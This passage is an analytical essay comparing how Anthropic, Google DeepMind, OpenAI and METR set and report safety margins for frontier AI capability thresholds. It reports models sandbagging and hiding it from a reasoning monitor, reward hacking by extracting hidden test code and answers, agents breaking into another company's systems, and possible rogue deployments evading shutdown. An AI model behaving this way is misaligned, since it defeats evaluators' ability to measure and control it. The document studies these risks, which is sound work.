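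The result depends on when the analyst thinks the faster period began. Suppose the best model's score rises by 3, 3, 3, 4 and 7 points in five successive quarters. If the faster period is the last two quarters, the average gain rises from 3 to 5.5 points per quarter, an acceleration of about 1.8, which is below the threshold. If it is only the last quarter, the gain rises from an average of 3.25 points to 7, an acceleration of about 2.2, which is above the threshold.

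This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, the frontier model that followed Opus 4.6. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of its system card, the index had accelerated by between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on the breakpoint. Against a threshold of 2, the realized factor was between 1.08 and 0.47. Anthropic still judged, with less confidence than ever, that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. The decision depended on the cause of the acceleration, which outsiders could not determine from benchmark scores.

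By August, the speedup had become harder to attribute. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article on the threshold (Zinner, 2026), reports that Anthropic was still fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup of 2025. But Anthropic also believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. It said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of 2.

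The private version of the report was less reassuring. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but also found it plausible that the overall figure had exceeded 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

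- realized factor = 2 ÷ 1.97 = 1.015
- margin of safety (required factor 1) = 0.015

A margin of 0.015 is not absurd in itself, since the Boeing 777's wing passed its test with a margin of 0.027. But Boeing had a close estimate of the load on its wing, while estimates of how fast AI progress is accelerating vary by far more than 1.5%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's later estimate for October as about 2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. That estimate uses a different baseline, but if it applied to the same threshold, the safety factor would be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.54.

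"Less than a factor of 2" was a defensible description of 1.97, but it would have been equally true of 1.2. Readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to 2, which was what they most needed to know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold.

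### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. The two are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

In the system card, Anthropic describes an exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks, one of them involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

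An outsider can estimate the speedup from these figures. Sixteen hours is two working days, so if the participants took that long, the model sped them up by a factor of 15 ÷ 2, or 7.5. The same calculation for Opus 5.5 gives 4.2, so the speedup grew by a factor of about 1.8 between the two models.

No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the 7.5 figure is not a measure of danger. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only superficially relevant. Much of the saved time went into plans that probably wouldn't have worked. A feasibility score of 8 might be far more worrying than another doubling in speed.

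Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the higher weapons threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed that conclusion. Without that number, the ratio cannot be calculated. The threshold concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic would have to say what speed, feasibility score or combination of the two it would accept as evidence of that. If it did so before testing the next model, readers could calculate a realized factor from results it already publishes.

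Anthropic wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff. METR (2026) also thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, though with some uncertainty. Anthropic also judged that the model had not accelerated research enough to meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz objected strongly to that decision because METR had just estimated that AI research at the company was running at about 1.9 times its earlier pace.

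A day after the release, Anthropic reported in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner compared the documents and points out that both can be true. The card covers one model, while Anthropic based the later determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because the company may "observe or expect" the doubling.

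There is good reason to act on expectations rather than wait for proof, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards.

But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not disclose in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It also redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If Anthropic published even a rough forecast, such as "2.5 times by March", readers could at least compare it with the outcome later.

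At this threshold, Anthropic plans to undertake ambitious security projects, keep complete logs of its AI development and have other AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour, and systematically test its models' goals. It also plans outside review of its Risk Reports, but that review is automatically required when the company concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold. If the threshold is met because of expected future models, it seems unclear whether any existing model has crossed it. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

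On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks fit, but sets no measured level at which a pause must begin or may end.

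## Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind and precautionary classifications at OpenAI

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI want to act before a model becomes dangerous but can't say exactly where danger begins. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds somewhat below its danger thresholds. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a danger threshold when the evidence suggests it has but isn't conclusive. Both practices leave a safety margin, but neither company now states how large it is.

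### Google DeepMind's first buffer

Google DeepMind calls its danger thresholds "critical capability levels". To set one, the company works out the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities it would need to do so if nobody added safeguards. It then uses "early warning evaluations" to test how close a model is to that level.

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. In a footnote, it described the tests as ones it was confident a model would pass before coming within a factor of 6 in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level.

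The required factor was therefore 6, as in Anthropic's policy of the previous year. The promise was slightly clearer, because Anthropic aimed for a gap of about 6x, while Google DeepMind treated 6x as a minimum. But Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold rise, which left a factor of 1.5 at the next test. Google DeepMind's testing interval was as large as its buffer:

- realized factor when a model only just fails the test: about 6
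- realized factor at the next test, after a sixfold rise: 6 ÷ 6 = 1

That leaves no margin for weak elicitation, or for the time needed to run the tests and introduce safeguards. The three-month rule might have brought the next test forward. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic estimated, effective compute rises about 2.4-fold in three months, which would leave a factor of about 2.5. But the rule would not help with a sudden jump. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model only 2 to 2.5 times as large, and a developer can increase size by that much from one model to the next.

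### Version 3.1

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, does not specify a testing interval in effective compute or the size of the buffer. The company now fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside Google. It reassesses later versions if they have gained abilities that could undermine its reasons for considering the model acceptable.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds should flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. They can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, so they need not be scores. The company describes them as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels.

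An outsider can estimate how large the buffer ought to be, because it has to cover the growth in capability between two assessments. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, the buffer must cover about a sixfold increase when assessments are six months apart, and about a 2.4-fold increase when they are three months apart. To find the buffer's actual size, a reader would need the alert threshold and the critical level on the same scale, but Google DeepMind defines the critical levels in words. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

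Version 3.1 also lacks one of the few numbers in the 2024 levels. In 2024, a model reached the first level for AI research if it could significantly accelerate work at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Under version 3.1, a model reaches the comparable level once it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. A model that could do this but hasn't yet been used for it doesn't count. An early alert is therefore especially important here, because a model reaches the critical level only after progress has sped up.

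When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. If the company concludes that the risks are acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. Since the threshold is supposed to be marginally below the critical level, a model that reaches it can be distant from that level only if the threshold was in the wrong place, for instance because the test was too easy, which does happen with tests of this kind. But readers who know neither the old threshold nor the new one can't tell whether the company fixed a bad test or relaxed a sound threshold to excuse the model.

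Version 3.1 also introduces "tracked capability levels", which mark the point where a model could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers a model's ability to understand its situation and get round basic oversight. These levels give the company an earlier reason to add safeguards, but they don't show how far a model is from the higher level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new levels and the stricter security standard, but finds the new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

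The required level of safeguards is no more definite. Google DeepMind will release a model that has reached a critical level if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, supported by a safety case. In judging this, it may consider which other models are publicly available. If a competitor's model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google DeepMind reasons that its own release adds little risk. That may well be true of a single release, but the requirement then weakens when competitors are careless, unlike the requirements in a building code, which don't depend on how neighboring houses were built.

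### Gemini 3.1 Pro reaches an alert threshold

Google DeepMind reports on individual models in model cards and in separate documents, such as its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, the company disclosed in its card for this later model that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that safeguards remained active.

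This result gives a range for the realized factor. The model's capability is at or above the alert threshold but below the critical level, so the factor is more than 1 and at most the size of the buffer. If the buffer were still sixfold, the factor could be anything from just over 1 to 6. If the critical level is only 10% above the alert threshold, the factor is at most 1.1. The announcement would be the same in both cases, although the first might leave months to prepare and the second perhaps only weeks.

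In engineering terms, a model that has crossed the alert threshold no longer meets the required factor, like the A380 wing that broke at 1.45. Google DeepMind doesn't treat this as a failure. Under version 3.1, a model is acceptable for release if it hasn't reached a critical or tracked level. An alert leads to further analysis and a response plan, but does not by itself stop a release.

Test scores alone would not show how far a model is from the critical level. Suppose a company has 12 hacking challenges, sets the alert at 6, and tests a model that solves 9. The model is past the alert, but the company may believe that even a model that solves all 12 would still be below the critical level, because real networks have defenders and the challenges don't. In that case, no result on these challenges can show how much distance is left. To judge that distance, readers would also need the pass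 mark for the alert, the company's estimate of what further ability would amount to the critical level, and its reasons for that estimate.

### High, Critical and "definitive evidence"

OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025, as its process for tracking and preparing for capabilities that could bring new risks of severe harm (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical, and covers three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

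In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers converging on a similar lower threshold, based on help for non-experts. It also considers a numerical limit on risk, which would measure the danger more directly, but finds this difficult to apply reliably because estimates of future risks are uncertain.

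OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025. The model was ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI activated the safeguards for High although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold. It later did the same for gpt-5-thinking. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. A month later, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. By July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed all three models of a new family at High in both biology and cybersecurity, including the fastest and cheapest one.

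| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | High | Critical | High |

### The biology scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the model's scores alongside "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. Four tests have a threshold for High, and all four cover practical laboratory knowledge that a novice would lack. Safety training makes the model refuse some questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

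| Test for High | Indicative threshold | Score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that only practitioners have | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests when refusals count as correct. OpenAI therefore gave it a precautionary High classification, and said laboratory studies with people might eventually change this conclusion.

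The third test shows how much the treatment of refusals can matter. It has 60 questions, so Astra's 63.3% corresponds to 38 correct answers and its adjusted 90% to 54, which means the model must have declined about 16 questions. The threshold is 48 correct answers, or 80%, so whether Astra reaches it depends on how it would have answered the questions it declined. If it had answered those correctly at the same rate as the others (38 of 44), it would have scored about 86%. Counting every refusal as correct is more cautious, but Astra exceeds the threshold under either assumption.

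Three of the four thresholds estimate how an expert at the 80th percentile would score. For the test with unpublished procedures, OpenAI tested 12 experts, so the threshold depends mostly on the third-highest score, and a different group of 12 might have produced a noticeably different threshold. The larger uncertainty is how test scores relate to danger. A model that answers written questions as well as a good virologist may or may not enable a novice to carry out the work, and nobody knows at what score a model would. OpenAI also believes that two of the tests may no longer distinguish between strong models, and is considering retiring them.

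OpenAI has four tests for the higher threshold, Critical, in which a model must predict the results of biological experiments. It kept the first from an earlier set and added the other three, which use unpublished data.

| Test for Critical | Indicative threshold | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
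| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a bacterial virus and its host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra missed all four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. The ratio of a score to its threshold means very little here, because it can depend on the scale used. The last test, for example, measures on a logarithmic scale how improbable the model considered the mutations that really happened. Astra scored 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40, a ratio of about 1.3. If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, the difference of 3.18 means that a model at the threshold would give the true mutations about 24 times as much probability as Astra did.

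OpenAI says three of these thresholds are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It doesn't say whether a single score above its threshold would have been enough for a Critical classification.

A test that OpenAI is retiring shows the problem in an extreme form. Models must predict which of five designed proteins will bind to a target, and the indicative threshold was 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, so their safety factors would be about 3.9 and infinite, respectively. A generally more capable model can't really be infinitely further from danger than its predecessor. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of Astra had inferred from a variable name that only one of the five proteins was correct, which they were not supposed to know.

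A model could also score low because it deliberately underperformed. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide that it was underperforming, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret. It did not find that Astra had done so in its real tests. But a safety margin based on low scores assumes that the model tried, and OpenAI is now less able to check this than before.

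### Critical in cybersecurity

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classified as Critical in any category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough for that classification. The first is that a model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

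OpenAI had much more direct evidence here than in biology. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without contributing any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the browser version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account.

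The results from outside testers were less clear. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Reasonable people could disagree over whether the evidence covers "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI decided that it did, which was sensible given what the model had done to the browser.

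This classification had larger consequences than the earlier ones, because a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored its use inside the company, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. The company had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after AI agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements.

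With the model at Critical, protection has to come from safeguards, and OpenAI published some measurements of these. On prompts designed to get around safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of prompts that succeeded therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8. If an attacker tried ten such prompts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time. OpenAI has further defences, such as classifiers and account bans, to catch what the model doesn't refuse.

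OpenAI requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no number for how large the reduction must be. Its leadership decided that the safeguards met this requirement, on the recommendation of an internal safety group that had seen a more detailed report. OpenAI keeps that report private because parts of it could help attackers. This justifies withholding details of the defences, but not the required level of risk reduction.

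### What a precautionary label leaves open

A precautionary classification is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty. Suppose safeguards would cost a company $10 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause an expected $1 billion of harm. If the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. The company doesn't need to know whether the chance is 2% or 98%, because it should add the safeguards either way.

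For the same reason, the label gives little information about the model's capability. A High model might be somewhat below the threshold, with a realized factor of 1.5, or far beyond it, with a factor of 0.3. OpenAI has given its leading models the same label in biology for 16 months, from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2 Astra, so the labels alone do not show whether the models improved.

The missing information becomes important as models approach the next threshold, where precaution is more burdensome. OpenAI placed Astra at High in biology because it could not show that the model was below that threshold. But it accepted low scores on four tests as sufficient evidence that Astra was below Critical, although it describes all its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. More effort at elicitation, such as OpenAI's deliberate training of its open-weight model gpt-oss for misuse, might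 narrow the gap between test results and actual capability.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less sure about the newer models. He doubts that they should be rated Critical in biology but isn't confident of this. Their scores on the tests for a High rating had fallen slightly, and he worries that the models recognize tests and may underperform on them.

In AI self-improvement, outsiders can at least work out afterwards how much time was left before a model reached High. GPT-6 Astra fixed about 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which had taken the company's researchers hours or days to solve. OpenAI said on 3 September that this was below its indicative threshold for High, and placed the model below High overall. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it placed at High. In September, OpenAI was therefore at most 75 days from having a High model, and probably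 less, because it had the new model before releasing it. The September classification did not show how close High was, since "below High" would have been equally accurate for a model years away from it.

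## METR's time horizons: a capability margin stated in hours of work

METR, which is independent of the developers, measures capability in hours of human work rather than with labels such as "below High". In late 2025, it named a level in hours that it still considered safe. Dividing that level by a model's time horizon gives a minimum safety factor that anyone can calculate. By mid-2026, however, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure models' capability, and its published assessments relied on other evidence.

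### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), defining it at a 50% success rate. The hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the model works on it. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its measurements, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

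1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of which a program can score. It began with about 170 and now has 228.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, typically with about four attempts per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of 1, 2 and 4 hours, that is 2 hours.
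3. For the 29% of tasks without usable human times, it relies on an expert's figure.
4. It runs the model six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.
5. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is logistic, with p as the chance of success and t as the length of the task:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon.

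For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These two points imply a β of about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. The predicted success rate falls slowly with task length and is still about 16% at 20 hours, more than seven times the 50% horizon. An attacker who can try many times may not need a 50% success rate.

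Measuring horizons at other success rates directly would be better, but the data don't allow it. According to a 2026 METR post on the method's limitations, a two-parameter curve can't fit high and low success rates separately. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. If even 2% of those tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon might come out as zero.

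METR bootstraps its confidence intervals. It repeatedly draws a new set of tasks from the existing ones, refits the curve, and takes the range that contains 95% of the results. The interval therefore mostly reflects which tasks happen to be in the set, and doesn't account for the possibility that all of these tasks are unlike the work that matters.

### A minimum factor for GPT-5 and its successor

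METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025 and found a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR also had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. METR concluded that further incremental development, meaning an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, was very unlikely to make either of two dangers possible.

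METR restated the two dangers in its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

- **Automated AI research:** AI systems speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise cause a runaway increase in capability.
- **Rogue replication:** AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and evade attempts to shut them down.

In November METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months and asked whether that would be enough for either danger. Its worst case for April 2026 was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, and it believed that most other extrapolations of the trend would stay under 20 hours. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon was below what either danger required, but did not say at what horizon either would begin.

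The 20 hours are similar to a toxicologist's highest dose without observed harm, because the true danger threshold should be higher. But toxicologists have tested their dose on animals, whereas nobody had yet seen a model with a 20-hour horizon. If METR's judgement was right, dividing 20 hours by a model's measured horizon gives a minimum for its realized safety factor.

| Horizon used | Length | Minimum realized factor |
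|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, best estimate | 2 h 17 min | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, best estimate | 2 h 42 min | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, upper confidence limit | 5 h 50 min | 3.4 |
| METR's worst case for April 2026 | 13 h 25 min | 1.5 |

METR did not set a required safety factor, but in effect it asked for a factor above 1 in the worst case six months ahead, which is stricter than asking for that on the day of the test.

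The scoring also affects the result. METR found that the model cheated in 14 of 385 runs and counted those runs as failures. It also found seven faulty or unclear tasks. If it had dropped those tasks and counted the cheating as success, the horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. The minimum factor would then be 3.8 at the estimate and 1.15 at the upper limit, instead of 7.4 and 3.4. METR considered even this result far from concerning, and no version of the calculation brings the factor below 1.

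### Why 20 hours seemed safe

The simplest of METR's reasons for its judgement concerns the tenfold speedup. Reviewing, correcting and understanding an AI system's code probably takes people more than 10% of the time they would need to write it themselves, at least in some areas. If people must still do that work, they can't become ten times as fast, even if the AI writes the code instantly. A tenfold speedup would therefore require almost full automation with very little oversight.

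Models were also too unreliable for that. METR expected the 80% horizon to remain about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

Success on tests also did not always carry over to real work. Agents that solved hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In METR's trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although models already had horizons of about an hour. Rogue replication would be harder still, because police and fraud investigators would be trying to stop the AI system.

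These are good reasons to think that a 20-hour horizon was not enough, but they are consistent with danger starting at 40 hours or at 400. Based on the best estimate of its horizon, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have a safety factor of 15 with a 40-hour threshold and 148 with a 400-hour threshold.

An outsider also can't fully check the claim that OpenAI's models would stay under 20 hours. OpenAI gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind it, and METR did not independently verify OpenAI's statements.

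### How long a factor lasts

A wing's safety factor hardly changes from one year to the next. An AI model's own factor may not change much either, but its developer will soon have a more capable model. If time horizons double every d months, each doubling halves the factor, so a factor of N falls to 1 after

d × log₂(N) months

A factor of 8 lasts three doublings of the time horizon. In its original paper, METR found a doubling time of about 7 months over the long run and about 4 months in the more recent data.

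| Minimum factor | Doublings until it reaches 1 | At 7 months per doubling | At 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 (best estimate) | 2.9 | 20 months | 12 months |
| 3.4 (upper limit) | 1.8 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1.5 (worst case for April 2026) | 0.6 | 4 months | 2 months |

Doubling the required factor therefore adds only one doubling time, or four to seven months, whether the factor rises from 4 to 8 or from 8 to 16.

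Part of that time may have passed before anyone outside the company sees the result. METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had similarly capable models 60 days before release. If the time horizon doubles every four months, 60 days is half a doubling, which divides the factor by about 1.4. A factor of 7.4 on the release date would be about 5.2 for the best model inside the company.

The doubling time also varies. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its first paper, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. The following month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That gives a minimum factor of 1.7 against the 20-hour level, three months after OpenAI's best model had one of 7.4. METR's worst case covered only OpenAI's models, so this doesn't refute it, but the frontier as a whole was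 moving faster than that forecast might suggest.

METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, which would shorten these times further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range of that estimate as 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. If a four-month doubling time for time horizons were halved, a factor of 8 would last 6 months instead of 12, with a range of about 4 to 11 months. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate concerns one company and other benchmarks.

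All these calculations assume fairly smooth progress. METR warned that it couldn't rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, either of which could use up a safety factor much sooner.

### When models outgrow the tasks

Measuring a 20-hour horizon requires many tasks of about that length and longer, and METR had very few. In November 2025, it estimated the longest horizon its task set could measure by constructing a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This composite agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, both below the 20 hours METR had called safe.

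METR also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and scored the results by hand. The projects were a program that tells users when and where to stargaze and a text-based adventure game. The models failed all five attempts at each project. This is consistent with a time horizon far below 20 hours, but it isn't strong evidence of one. At the 16% success rate that the fitted curve gives for 20-hour tasks, ten independent attempts would all fail about 17% of the time.

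METR enlarged the task set in January 2026, but acknowledged that it still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon now depended mainly on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

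| Model and treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counted as failure | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 877 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counted as success | over 270 hours | not given | not given |

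At 167 working hours a month, 11,400 hours is almost six years of work. The interval became so wide because discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a model this capable.

Sol's factor against the old 20-hour level is 1.8 with METR's standard scoring and 0.5 at the upper limit. The best estimate is 0.28 if the runs are discarded. A factor below 1 would mean that METR's argument from November no longer applied. It would not mean that Sol was dangerous, because 20 hours was never the danger threshold.

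METR did not consider any of the three horizons robust, but it concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This inference is reasonable, but it does not provide a level in hours that a reader could use to calculate a safety factor.

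METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, which looked at more than capability and covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. But it concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or protected one from a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

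This conclusion combines what the agents can do with how well the companies can catch and stop them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* similarly proposes to examine developers' internal incidents, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI speeds up research. That covers more of the danger than a time horizon does, but it gives readers a judgement about safeguards and capability together, with no ratio for either.

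METR has continued to measure capability. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Tidy tasks and automatic scoring

METR's tasks are easier to specify and score than most paid work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's time-horizon chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. METR rejects that reading. It says that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. It also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks parts of it. When METR tried an agent on a few real tasks from its trial with developers, the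 code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

If the tests make models look more capable than they are in practice, the real distance to danger is larger than the calculated one, so the safety factor mostly errs on the side of caution. But some harmful work is as easy to check as the test tasks. A program that breaks into a computer either works or doesn't, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds. METR's Frontier Risk Report found that agents could already do days or weeks of expert work where progress is easy to verify, including finding security flaws. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents. The calculated distance is therefore more cautious for rogue replication than for cyberattacks.

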